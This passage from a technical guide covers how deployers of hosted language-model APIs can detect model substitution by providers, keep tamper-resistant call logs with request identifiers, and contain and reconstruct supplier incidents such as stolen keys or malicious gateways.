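| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model that is cheaper to run | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a related model that is cheaper to run | 89% | 100% |

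When required to accept the same range of honest settings, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and another two-sample test detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main short-answer comparisons. API-TAIL did much better, but still had difficulty detecting the previous release of the same model. On long answers, its detection rate ranged from zero to 69% depending on who served that release, so the substitute's settings matter as well as its weights. The researchers made these mixtures themselves, so the results are not evidence that any provider substituted a model.

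The list of honest settings also has to be complete. When it omitted penalties for repeated words, the method flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. One provider openly adds its own instructions, and even with the full list, the method flagged it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on what the customer thinks it is buying.

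An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The method cannot test Claude, GPT or closed Gemini models.

### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, usually as logarithms. These give a tester much more information about the model than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" as the prompt and requests a one-token answer. The tester repeats the request several times, averages the log probability of each token and compares the averages with earlier ones. In experiments on open-weight models, this test detected changes as small as one step of further training.

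Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for a 100-question benchmark. Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints for more than four months detected about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks AI and 0.8 at the provider Chutes.

The main weakness is that many endpoints don't return these probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter did, and in March 2025 Anthropic's API returned none. The probabilities also vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in changing groups and on different chips. Comparing an endpoint's current probabilities with its past ones can reveal a change, but checking which model is running requires the specified model's probabilities as a reference.

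### Watermarks in reasoning summaries

Some hosted models show a short summary of their reasoning with each answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use these summaries to carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice. An outside auditor gives each model a secret list of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes its summaries use those tokens slightly more often. The provider runs the add-on when it writes summaries. Later the auditor needs only a summary and the name of the claimed model. The auditor counts the tokens from that model's list and checks whether there are as many as the model should produce.

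In the October 2026 experiments, the method reliably detected swaps to another model family or size, with few false alarms. Heavy rewriting of the summaries and attempts to forge the watermark both weakened it.

Once it is running, the test needs less information than most, but the provider has to cooperate at the start. It also checks only the summary, so a provider could use the stated model to write the summary and a cheaper one to write the answer without the auditor noticing.

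### Hardware attestation

Attestation can give much stronger evidence of which model a provider serves than the text of the answers can. The gateway that Xie and colleagues built proves only which forwarding code it runs, but a provider can use the same approach for the model itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the graphics processor adds its own signed report to the main processor's.

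The attestation also has to cover the weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the attested software contains hashes of the expected model files. At startup, the software checks the downloaded files against these hashes and loads the model only if they match. If the customer's connection ends inside this protected system, the customer can rule out partial substitution without relying on probability, because the attested code determines which model handles each request.

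The computing overhead is small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of speed with one request at a time, but only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to a busy provider's load.

Few customers can use hardware attestation, because the provider has to offer it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the APIs of four large vendors and found no hardware attestation of model requests. If Anthropic published a hash for a Claude model, customers could confirm that the same file was still running. But because the weights are closed, they would still have to take Anthropic's word that this file was the model it had tested and described. They would also have to trust the chip maker.

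### What researchers found at unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models through their own accounts without saying where the answers come from. Many customers use them because the official API is expensive or unavailable in their country. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all, between September and December 2025.

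The researchers used fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the right model but not closely. To measure the method's errors, the researchers set up three honest endpoints and three that substituted a different model. Fingerprinting raised false alarms in 3% of trials and missed 5% of substitutions. If those rates hold for live services, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average, so chance can't explain the eleven mismatches found.

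It is less certain which models were actually served. At two services, the model offered as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet both services scored within eight percentage points of the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam, which is surprisingly good for a model of that size. The method may have misidentified the substitute, or the services may have used more than one model. In four of the eleven mismatches, the matched model was a larger or newer one from the same company, which doesn't look like simple cost-cutting.

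A service can pass a fingerprint test and still give less accurate answers than the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.8% on the official API. The researchers suspect that the services limited the length of the model's reasoning. They also found no link between a service's prices and its loss of accuracy.

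The study covers a part of the market with very little transparency. It excluded OpenRouter and official cloud platforms because they disclose where they send requests, so the 45.8% figure doesn't measure how often those platforms substitute models.

### How many probes a test needs

Suppose another model answers a share r of requests, and the tester recognises each substituted answer with probability d. One probe then exposes the substitution with probability rd. If the probes are independent and there are no false alarms, the chance that n probes catch at least one substituted answer is

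1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ

With r = 0.1, d = 0.2 and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.98. A test that recognises only one substitute in five can therefore work well if the tester repeats it enough.

Suppose the tester also mistakes 1% of genuine answers for substituted ones. An honest endpoint then produces two suspicious answers in 200 on average, and the chance of at least one is 87%, so the tester has to see several suspicious answers before raising an alarm. With 10% substitution, the chance that any one answer looks suspicious is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029, or about six in 200 probes.

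| Probes | Suspicious answers needed for an alarm | Chance of flagging an honest endpoint | Chance of detecting 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 87% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 5 | 5% | 69% |
| 200 | 6 | 2% | 52% |
| 400 | 8 | 5% | 89% |

Keeping false alarms to about 5% reduces the detection rate from 98% to 69%, and the tester must double the number of probes to raise it to 89%.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin derive a general rule for how the number of probes needed to detect substitution depends on r, the share of answers that come from the substitute model. If the substitute often gives answers that the real model almost never would, the number of probes grows roughly as 1/r, so halving r doubles it. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, the number grows roughly as 1/r², so halving r quadruples it.

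Real probes may not be independent. During the 2025 routing fault at Anthropic, follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so 200 probes in one conversation could all have reached an unaffected server. Probes are better spread over separate conversations and different times of day.

### A daily set of probes

A deployer can run a modest version of these tests itself. It sends the same short prompts every day, using the same key, gateway and settings as its live application, and saves the answers. The answers from the first week or two serve as a baseline. If the deployer uses a gateway, it can also send the prompts directly to the model maker through a separate account and compare the two sets of answers.

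A customer that buys a closed model directly from its maker has no better reference than its own earlier results, so it would miss a substitution present from the start. If a cloud platform offers the same snapshot, the customer can at least compare the two services.

A test can use fewer prompts if they are sensitive to small changes in the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where two options for the first output token are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can change which one is more likely. They sent random prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that gave different answers. They then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, using five of these prompts and three answers to each.

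The researchers found eight lasting changes. Even hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year, though they chose cheap models. The method needs a temperature near zero, which newer Claude models reject. Fifteen answers a day are also too few to detect partial substitution, since only one or two would come from the other model if it handled 10% of requests.

To detect partial substitution, the deployer needs closer to the 200 probes above. At $20 per million output tokens, 200 answers of ten tokens each cost four cents a day, plus a little for the input. If the model first generates 500 thinking tokens for each answer, the cost rises to about $2 a day.

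A 5% false-alarm rate also means about 19 false alarms a year when the test runs daily. Repeating the full set after each alarm, and acting only if the second run agrees, reduces this to about one a year. It also lowers the chance of detecting a 10% substitution on any given day from 69% to 48%. If the substitution continues, the deployer still has a 96% chance of catching it within five days.

A confirmed change shows that the distribution of an endpoint's answers has changed, but not why. A new setting, a software update, a routing fault or a different model could all have the same effect. One of the eight changes that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one. Someone who saw only the test results might have suspected a secret swap.

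A test also does not show intent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and its answers match another, but they say explicitly that this does not establish what the operator meant to do. A deployer that finds a change can investigate it as it would a sudden fall in its weekly test score, and should also check the provider's public notices.

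## Request identifiers and the log a deployer should keep

A deployer that discovers a stolen key, a hostile gateway or a changed model has to work out which of its calls the problem affected. Responses carry identifiers that let the deployer and the provider refer to the same call. The deployer has to save these identifiers when the responses arrive, with enough other details to make sense of them months later.

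### What a response contains

Suppose the shop's support assistant asks Claude where a parcel is, and Claude returns a tool call to look it up. Shortened, and in the format Anthropic uses in its documentation, the response might look like this:

```
request-id: req_018EeWyXxfu5pfWkrYcMdjWG

{
  "id": "msg_013Zva2CMHLNnXjNJJKqJ2EF",
  "model": "claude-sonnet-5",
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",
  "usage": {"input_tokens": 1840, "output_tokens": 62}
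}
```

The first line is a header, which is information sent with the answer. It holds the request identifier, the string a provider assigns to one API call. The part in braces is part of the body, where "id" is the response identifier the provider assigns to the generated answer and "model" is the model name the provider reports.

Providers use different names for these fields, as the table shows.

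| Service | Request identifier | Response identifier | Reported model | Configuration fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Chat Completions) | x-request-id header | id | model | system_fingerprint, now deprecated |
| Anthropic | request-id header | id | model | None |
| Google (Gemini API and Google Cloud) | None in the response format | responseId | modelVersion | None |
| Amazon Bedrock | x-amzn-requestid header | Depends on the model and operation | Depends on the model and operation | None |
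| Azure OpenAI | apim-request-id header | id | model | system_fingerprint |

Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* also lists createTime, the time the request was made to the server. With Claude Platform on AWS, each response has two request identifiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a customer needs Amazon's x-amzn-requestid to find the call in CloudTrail and Anthropic's request-id to ask Anthropic about it. CloudTrail adds an eventID, which AWS says identifies the log entry, not the call.

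Headers are easy to lose because client libraries usually return only the response body to the application. Anthropic's Python library exposes the request identifier as a property called _request_id, and OpenAI's libraries have a similar property. To read any other header, the developer has to get the raw response from the library.

OpenAI does not treat changes to the length or format of its identifiers as breaking changes. The log should therefore store them as plain text in a field that can hold longer values, and software should not infer meaning from them.

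### What the identifiers can prove

A request identifier lets the provider's support staff find a call. If they confirm that the identifier belongs to the deployer's account, that is good evidence that the call reached the provider. The identifier alone is weak evidence, because providers normally don't sign it, and anyone who can edit the response or the log can make one up. The identifier also doesn't show who was using the key.

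Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service* (2024) shows how to use the apim-request-id from a response to find the matching entry in Azure's diagnostic log. The entry recorded the duration, the model's name and version, and whether Azure had streamed the answer. If the application had signed in with a Microsoft identity instead of an API key, the entry also identified the program that made the call.

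A sample response in the same post included a second identifier and a header called x-ms-region, with the value "East US". This is the location of the customer's Azure instance, but the model may have run elsewhere if the customer chose a wider routing option. Microsoft lists only apim-request-id among the response headers for chat requests, so a deployer shouldn't rely on the others in an investigation.

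The response identifier connects a saved answer to the provider's record of it. OpenAI customers can also use it to retrieve an answer they chose to store. The identifier doesn't protect the text, because a gateway can rewrite an answer without changing the identifier.

The model name in a response is the provider's own statement. If the request used an alias, the name may show which snapshot the alias pointed to that day. An unexpected name can indicate an automatic fallback. A matching name is much less informative, because it does not show which weights produced the answer or whether the serving software worked properly. During Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, requests that named the right model still went to the wrong servers.

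A configuration fingerprint is a short code for the setup behind a model. In OpenAI's *Chat*, the system_fingerprint field represents "the backend configuration that the model runs with". It was meant for customers who set a seed, a number that makes identical requests more likely to produce identical answers. If the answers changed, a new fingerprint suggested that OpenAI had changed something on its side, but did not show whether it was the weights, software or hardware. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, a warning to developers not to rely on it. Microsoft still tells Azure customers in its reference to monitor the field.

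OpenAI can also return a service_tier field with the processing tier that served the request, which may differ from the one the customer asked for. A difference in tier can explain a slow answer or an unexpected charge even when the model has not changed.

A gateway may replace the provider's identifiers with its own. APIYI, a company that runs a gateway, returns its own identifier in a separate header and warns that x-request-id is usually empty. OpenAI's library reads only x-request-id for its _request_id property. A deployer that switched to this gateway without changing its code would save mostly blank values, and might not notice until it needed the identifiers. The deployer should log the gateway's identifier and find out in advance whether the gateway company keeps the provider's identifier, and for how long.

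### Identifiers that the deployer supplies

A request that times out may leave the deployer without an identifier, because the deployer never receives the response that carries it. The deployer then can't tell whether the provider received the request, processed it and charged for it.

OpenAI lets a deployer send its own identifier with each request in a header called X-Client-Request-Id. OpenAI logs the value for its main endpoints, and its support staff can use it to check whether and when a request arrived. The deployer has to add the header itself and use a new value each time. The request fails if the value is longer than 512 characters or contains anything outside the basic ASCII set of letters, digits and symbols.

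Bedrock accepts up to 16 labelled values with each request, according to AWS's *Per-request metadata tagging*. They are mainly for dividing costs between teams, but one can hold the deployer's identifier. Only the Converse operations accepted these values until May 2026, when AWS extended the feature to the InvokeModel operations (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution*, 2026).

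Azure OpenAI passes through and returns up to ten custom headers, but Microsoft warns customers not to depend on this because it plans to stop in future versions. Anthropic's guidance on request identifiers describes no equivalent. After a timeout, a Claude customer would have to ask about a call by its time, key and model, which may not be enough to identify it on a busy account.

The identifier should be a random string, because an order number or email address would put personal data into the provider's logs, where it might stay longer than the prompt. A deployer that uses a gateway should check that the gateway forwards the header.

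### A complete log record

The table shows what the shop might record for the parcel request. The two identifiers come from Anthropic's examples, and the other values are invented.

| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace number | shop-7f3a91c2 | Which conversation and customer does this call belong to? |
| Attempt | 1 | Was it a retry? |
| Start, first text, end (UTC) | 4 December 2026, 09:14:02.118, 09:14:03.020, 09:14:04.391 | Did it happen during the incident? |
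| Endpoint | Anthropic, /v1/messages | Which company received the text? |
| API version | 2026-10-21 | Did a change of format cause the error? |
| Model requested | claude-sonnet-5 | What did the shop ask for? |
| Model reported | claude-sonnet-5 | Did the provider or a gateway switch models? |
| Region requested | US | What had the shop promised its customers? |
| Region reported | US | Did the text leave the permitted area? |
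| Request identifier | req_018EeWyXxfu5pfWkrYcMdjWG | Which call should the provider look up? |
| Response identifier | msg_013Zva2CMHLNnXjNJJKqJ2EF | Which answer did this call produce? |
| Key label | support-live-03 | Did the call use a stolen key? |
| Gateway version | In-house gateway 4.2 | Did the call pass through a malicious release? |
| Library version | Client library 2.8.1 | Was the code that held the key safe? |
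| Settings | Instructions version 31, tool list version 6, limit of 1,024 output tokens | Did the shop itself change something? |
| Tool calls | track_parcel, approved automatically, succeeded | What did the answer cause the application to do? |
| Tokens | 1,840 in, 62 out | Do the usage record and the bill agree? |
| Result | Status 200, stopped for a tool, no error | Did the call fail, and why? |
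| Text | Location in a separate store, and a hash | Can an investigator recover or recognise the text? |

The software should write the first part of the record before it sends the request and add the rest when the answer arrives. If the software crashes in between, the unfinished record still shows that there was a call.

If the provider returns no region, the field should stay blank. Copying the requested region into it would make an assumption look like something the provider reported. On Bedrock, the shop could fill in the region later from CloudTrail.

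The key label must identify the key without revealing any of it. The key's name or number in the provider's console works well, since the same name may appear in the usage record. The log must leave out the header that contains the key itself, which logging software can easily capture by accident. For example, a fault in LiteLLM in March 2026 could write keys to logs.

Package versions in the log are most useful after an attack on a package. When LiteLLM 1.107.0 turned out to be malicious, a deployer who had logged them could have listed the affected machines and keys with one search, instead of reconstructing from installation records which machine ran which version and when.

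The log should also record failed calls in full. A 401 error from Anthropic can reveal an application that still uses a revoked key, and a 404 error can mean that a model has been retired. The log should include the error message because the status code alone may be ambiguous. Anthropic returns a 400 error both for a badly formed request and when a customer reaches a spending limit it set for itself. The model's provider has no record of some failures. For example, Cloudflare rejects requests to Anthropic that are too large before they reach Anthropic's API servers.

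OpenAI returns its own processing time in a header, openai-processing-ms. If the shop waits nine seconds for an answer and OpenAI reports two seconds of processing, the other seven passed on the network, in a gateway or in the shop's own software. A hostile gateway could cause such a delay, but so could an ordinary overload.

### Retries and streamed answers

Anthropic's client libraries retry a failed request twice by default, so one call in the application's code can reach the provider as three requests. A log that saves only the final result will then contain fewer requests than the provider's usage record, and the difference can look like use of a stolen key.

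Each attempt should have its own record, with the same trace number and a new attempt number. Suppose the shop's first attempt fails because Anthropic is overloaded, the second gets no answer within 30 seconds, and the third succeeds. Only the second record will lack a request identifier. The shop should mark that attempt's outcome as unknown, because Anthropic may have generated an answer and charged for it.

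To see every attempt, a deployer can turn off the library's retries and write its own, or it can record traffic at the network level. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* recommends the second approach. Each attempt to send a request gets its own span, which is OpenTelemetry's record of one operation.

When the outcome of requests is unknown, the deployer can check OpenAI's Service Health page. If it shows no errors matching those reported by the deployer's software, the requests probably never reached OpenAI. The usual causes are network faults, intermediaries and timeouts that the deployer has set too short.

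Streaming, in which the provider sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, causes different gaps in the log. The headers arrive first, usually with the status code 200, which means success. The application should save the request identifier then, because the connection may break later. Anthropic warns that an error can occur after the 200, so the log should also record how the stream ended.

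OpenAI gives every piece of a streamed answer the same response identifier, so the log can store the assembled answer once. The token count comes only in the last piece, and only if the application requested it. If the stream breaks, the count may never arrive. The log should then record the count as "unknown" rather than zero, because zeros would make the deployer's total too low and create another false difference from the bill. It should also record how much of the answer arrived and whether the application acted on a tool call before the break.

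### What Bedrock can log for its customers

Bedrock can write part of this log. Its invocation log records the time, the region that received the request, the request identifier, the caller's identity, token counts and the full prompt and answer. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock fills in every field except the labelled values that the customer sends. Malware inside the application can therefore send misleading labels, but it can't directly write a false identity or token count.

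The log is off by default, and the customer has to set it up separately in each region, so a thief's calls to a region the customer never uses may go unrecorded. The model field holds the name given in the request, which may be an inference profile, so it doesn't always show where the model ran.

The invocation log also covers only bedrock-runtime, one of Bedrock's two main endpoints. Customers who use OpenAI's or Anthropic's libraries with Bedrock may connect to the other, bedrock-mantle. CloudTrail records model calls on bedrock-runtime by default and free of charge, but records those on bedrock-mantle only if the customer turns on extra logging and pays for it, as AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains.

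Calls through bedrock-mantle appear under the event name CreateInference and a different event source. An alert for stolen keys that looks for InvokeModel and Converse, the names in AWS's catalogue of attack techniques, would therefore miss them even with the extra logging on.

With that logging on, each entry includes the network address, the client library's name and the identifier of the AWS access key. The GetInference event records when someone retrieved a stored answer, which would help a company find out whether a thief read old conversations. CloudTrail copies the customer's labelled values word for word, so they should never contain secrets.

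A platform's log cannot replace the deployer's own. Bedrock has no record of which of the shop's customers asked the question, what the application did with the answer, or which version of the shop's instructions was in use.

### Comparison with OpenTelemetry

Many monitoring products use OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which give the fields of a model call standard names. This lets a deployer change monitoring products without renaming every field. The table compares the record above with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

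| Field in the record | OpenTelemetry name | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | gen_ai.provider.name | Required |
| Model requested | gen_ai.request.model | Required if available |
| Model reported | gen_ai.response.model | Recommended |
| Response identifier | gen_ai.response.id | Recommended |
| Token counts | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens and output_tokens | Recommended |
| Error | error.type | Required if the call failed |
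| Tool's name and call identifier | gen_ai.tool.name and gen_ai.tool.call.id | Recommended |
| Prompts and answers | gen_ai.input.messages and gen_ai.output.messages | Off unless the deployer opts in |
| Request identifier, region, key label | No generative AI field | The deployer adds its own |

The request identifier and key label are among the most useful fields after a supplier incident. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a longer list of fields, also omits them. Its conventions are mainly for measuring speed, cost and errors, for which a key label matters little. A deployer can record the request identifier through OpenTelemetry's HTTP conventions, which let it save chosen headers, and add the key label as a separate field.

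The provider's name in a log can be wrong, even though the field has a standard name. The monitoring software infers the provider, and it may label the many companies that imitate OpenAI's API as OpenAI. The server's address and the reported model can help identify the real provider.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate project in June 2026 and that they still had no official release on 21 August. Some names have changed, such as gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens, which became gen_ai.usage.input_tokens. An investigator who searches a year of logs under only the new name could miss the older months.

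Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of spans to save money. A 10% sample is enough to measure average speed, but it would leave out nine of every ten calls that a thief or a malicious package made. The call log has to include every call, even if the monitoring system doesn't.

### Protecting the log

An intruder who controls the application may try to delete its log. The application should therefore be able to add records but not read, change or delete them. Investigators need permission to read the log but not to edit it. Ideally, the log is kept in a separate cloud account with different administrators, so that an intruder with one stolen administrator login can't destroy both the application and the evidence.

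Many cloud platforms offer write-once storage, which refuses to change or delete a file before a set date. A deployer can also link its records with hashes, so that later changes become visible:

1. The logging software computes a hash of the first record.
2. It adds that hash to the second record before hashing the second record, and continues in the same way.
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to a system that other people control.
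4. An investigator recomputes the hashes and compares them with the saved ones.

If someone changes or removes an old record, every later hash changes too. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, but the result would not match the hashes stored elsewhere. The intruder could still alter records from the current hour. Neither chaining the hashes nor storing them elsewhere helps if the intruder already controls the application and makes it write false records from the start, so the provider's separate record remains valuable.

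### How long to keep it

Notices from suppliers can arrive months after an intrusion. Fireworks' customers did not learn the start date of the first intrusion until 106 days later. By then, a deployer that kept its logs for 30 days would have had none from the first 76 days. In the LiteLLM case, 147 days passed between the leak of the master key and the malicious release.

A year of metadata, meaning the whole record except the text of prompts and answers, would have covered both cases. At about one kilobyte per record, a million calls a day produce roughly 365 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. A year would still be too short when an intruder uses keys three years after they leak, as probably happened with the AWS keys from 2022.

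#### The EU AI Act

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically, as far as the logs are under their control. Deployers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether people can repay a loan. An assistant that finds parcels would not normally count as high-risk.

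These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Act uses "provider" differently from most API documentation. If a company builds a recruitment tool on Claude and offers it under its own name, the company is the provider of that tool, even though Anthropic runs the model. Article 19 requires providers, like deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the company also uses the tool to hire its own staff, it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

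The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it doesn't prescribe request identifiers or key labels. A company could therefore comply with it and still be unable to trace a stolen key. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, limits what companies can keep, because it forbids them from holding personal data for longer than they need it. A company can keep six months of logs without storing every customer's full conversations for that long.

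### Full text or metadata

The main argument for storing prompts and answers is that metadata doesn't record what they contained. If a hostile gateway handled 10,000 of the shop's requests, the metadata would show which customers were involved. It wouldn't show which of them had mentioned a medical problem or pasted a password, so the shop would have to send them all the same vague warning. The metadata also wouldn't show whether the gateway had changed an answer.

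The argument against logging prompts and answers is that the text becomes another store to steal, as the thefts of Notion's chats and Cursor's session records showed. A provider's promise of zero data retention doesn't cover the deployer's own copy. By default, OpenTelemetry records no prompts or answers. For live systems that need the text, OpenTelemetry recommends storing it separately, with its own access rules, and keeping only a reference in the main log. That limits who can read the text, but an intruder who reaches the separate store can still read all of it.

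A deployer can instead keep a hash of each text and delete the text itself. The hash can identify a copy that turns up elsewhere, but an investigator can't use it to see what a customer wrote. If Notion had stored a hash of each conversation with the workspace's name, it could have matched the unlabelled conversations stolen from Fireworks to their owners. This would have worked only for exact copies, because a single extra space changes the hash.

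A thief who steals the log can also recover short or predictable texts from ordinary hashes. For example, a computer can hash all 100 million possible eight-digit order numbers within minutes and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret that the deployer stores elsewhere, so the thief needs both the log and the secret.

Redaction removes sensitive details before the text reaches the log. It will miss some of them and can also remove evidence. If every order number becomes "[number]", the shop can't tell whether the assistant looked up the wrong customer's parcel. Replacing each customer's details with a consistent code, such as "customer 4127", keeps the conversation understandable, but the list that links codes to people then needs its own protection.

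Encryption preserves the whole text. The logging software can encrypt each day's text with a new key, then encrypt that key with a public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt it. The deployer keeps the private key outside the live system and can require two people to approve its use. Someone who copies the log can't read the text. Deleting a day's key also makes that day's text unreadable in old backups. The scheme can't stop malware in the application from reading text before encryption, and a deployer that loses the private key can no longer read the evidence.

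A deployer can also delete text early and keep metadata for longer. Storing text for 30 days instead of a year reduces what a thief can take at any one time by about 92%. But in the Fireworks case, a customer that kept text for 30 days and stopped all deletion on 9 October, the day Uber received its notice, would have had text going back only to 9 September. It would have lost the text from the first 37 days of the intrusion, while keeping text for 90 days would have preserved it all.

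These methods work better together. An application like the shop's could reasonably keep metadata with keyed hashes for a year, and encrypted text with passwords and API keys removed for 90 days. The shop also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as a supplier reports a problem, because the oldest text may otherwise expire while people are still discussing the first notice.

Other applications justify a different balance. A counselling service might store no text at all, because a theft would do more harm than an incomplete investigation. A company whose coding agents run commands on live systems has good reason to keep the commands for as long as the metadata, because they show what the agent did and are usually shorter than the conversations around them. Commands can contain passwords, so they need the same redaction and encryption as the rest of the text.

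## Containing a supplier incident and reconstructing what happened

A deployer usually has to act on a supplier's first notice before anyone knows how much an intruder took. NIST's current guidance for such cases is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It gives principles rather than detailed steps, because procedures change too often and differ too much between organisations for one fixed document to cover. It suggests that each organisation write its own procedures for its most common incidents. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, whereas it usually took a day or two when NIST published the previous edition in 2012.

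### From the first notice to restored service

Suppose the shop's gateway company emails at 14:00 on a Tuesday to say that an intruder may have read its customers' stored keys. The shop might respond as follows:

1. Put one person in charge and start a written record of every action, with times in UTC.
2. Fix the earliest and latest possible times of misuse. The earliest is the last moment at which the shop knows the key was safe, such as the day it gave the key to the gateway company. The latest is when the provider starts refusing the key.
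3. Save the evidence. Export the provider's usage record, suspend deletion of the call log, and copy the list of keys, users and settings.
4. Cut off the affected key, package, plugin or provider.
5. Stop tools that can act on the world, such as those that issue refunds, send email or change code.
6. Restore service through a clean route, without tools at first, then turn the tools back on one at a time.
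7. Widen the search to other keys, machines and suppliers that the same intruder could have reached.

The date in a supplier's notice is only the earliest one the supplier knows about. Fireworks first gave its customers the date 6 October, then later changed it to 3 August. A customer that had already searched from the day it first stored a key with Fireworks would not have needed to search again.

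Saving evidence should not delay revoking the key. If two people are available, one can export records while the other revokes the key. Someone working alone should revoke the key first, because the provider's usage record will normally still be available an hour later.

The order also depends on the kind of event.

| Event | Do first | Then | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Revoke it | Save records, look for keys the thief created, deploy a replacement | Waiting to learn how the key leaked |
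| Malicious library, gateway or plugin | Disconnect it and stop its tools | From a clean computer, revoke every key it could read; copy its disk and memory; rebuild it; issue new keys | Giving a new key to an infected machine |
| Breach at a supplier | Stop sending it text and revoke the keys it holds | Ask it to preserve its records and hand over the affected data, then have it delete the rest | Deleting the data before anyone has a copy |
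| Changed model or region | Pause automatic actions that depend on the answers | Save dated test answers, choose another version or route, review earlier answers | Revoking keys, which causes an outage and solves nothing |

An infected machine should stay switched on but disconnected from the network until someone has copied its memory, because malware that exists only in memory disappears when the power goes off. A small team that can't copy memory can usually still save a snapshot of the disk through its cloud platform.

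Nelson and colleagues advise responders to search other likely targets as well as the systems they already know are affected, because an intruder may otherwise continue elsewhere unnoticed. If one key is stolen from a gateway, the shop should therefore check every key it has ever stored there, including those for test systems.

It also helps to decide how long each emergency measure will last, because a temporary workaround with no end date can easily become part of the live system. The shop might turn off refunds for a few hours and use another gateway for two weeks, but ban permanent keys on that gateway for good.

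### Revoking at once or avoiding an outage

Revoking a key before its replacement is ready interrupts the service, while waiting gives a possible thief more time. A rough calculation can help to decide between them. Let C be the cost of an hour's outage, L the loss from an hour of theft, and p the probability that a thief is using the key. If the replacement takes t hours to deploy, revoking at once costs about C × t and waiting costs about p × L × t. The time cancels out, so revoking at once is cheaper when

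p > C / L

Suppose an hour without the assistant costs the shop $500, and the shop's rate limits would let a thief spend $10,000 an hour. C / L is then 5%. If the shop is notified that an intruder may have read the key, the chance of theft is probably higher than that, so the shop should revoke the key immediately. If a hard spending limit leaves only $300 for the rest of the month, a thief can't cost the shop more than that, and waiting an hour for the replacement key is reasonable.

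The calculation is much less useful if the key can also read stored conversations or files. A thief might copy them all within minutes, and the shop can't put a reliable price on the harm to its customers. Revoking the key immediately is then nearly always right. But an outage can also harm people, so a clinic that uses a model to sort urgent messages should have staff ready to read them before it revokes the key, even if this delays revocation by ten minutes.

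A third option is to let the intruder continue under observation. Nelson and colleagues accept that this can produce evidence, but warn that the intruder may gain more access in the meantime and tell responders to consult their lawyers first. Watching the intruder adds little in ordinary LLMjacking, since the provider's usage record already shows much of what the thief did.

Under the guidance, organisations should also write down who has the authority to disconnect or shut down systems. In a small company, the engineer on call should be able to revoke any model key without asking a manager. An unnecessary revocation causes a short outage, but leaving a compromised key active because a manager didn't answer the phone at night could do far more damage.

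### Comparing the usage record with the call log

Once the immediate danger is over, the deployer has to work out which calls the incident affected. Let P be the set of calls in the provider's usage record and D the set in the deployer's call log, for the same key and period. The deployer matches the calls in P and D by request identifier, which sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Possible incident | Innocent explanations |
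|---|---|---|
| In P but not D | A thief used the key | Unlogged retries, a forgotten program, a crash before the log was saved |
| In D but not P | A gateway sent the call elsewhere | The request never arrived, the gateway answered from a cache, the usage record covers another account or region |
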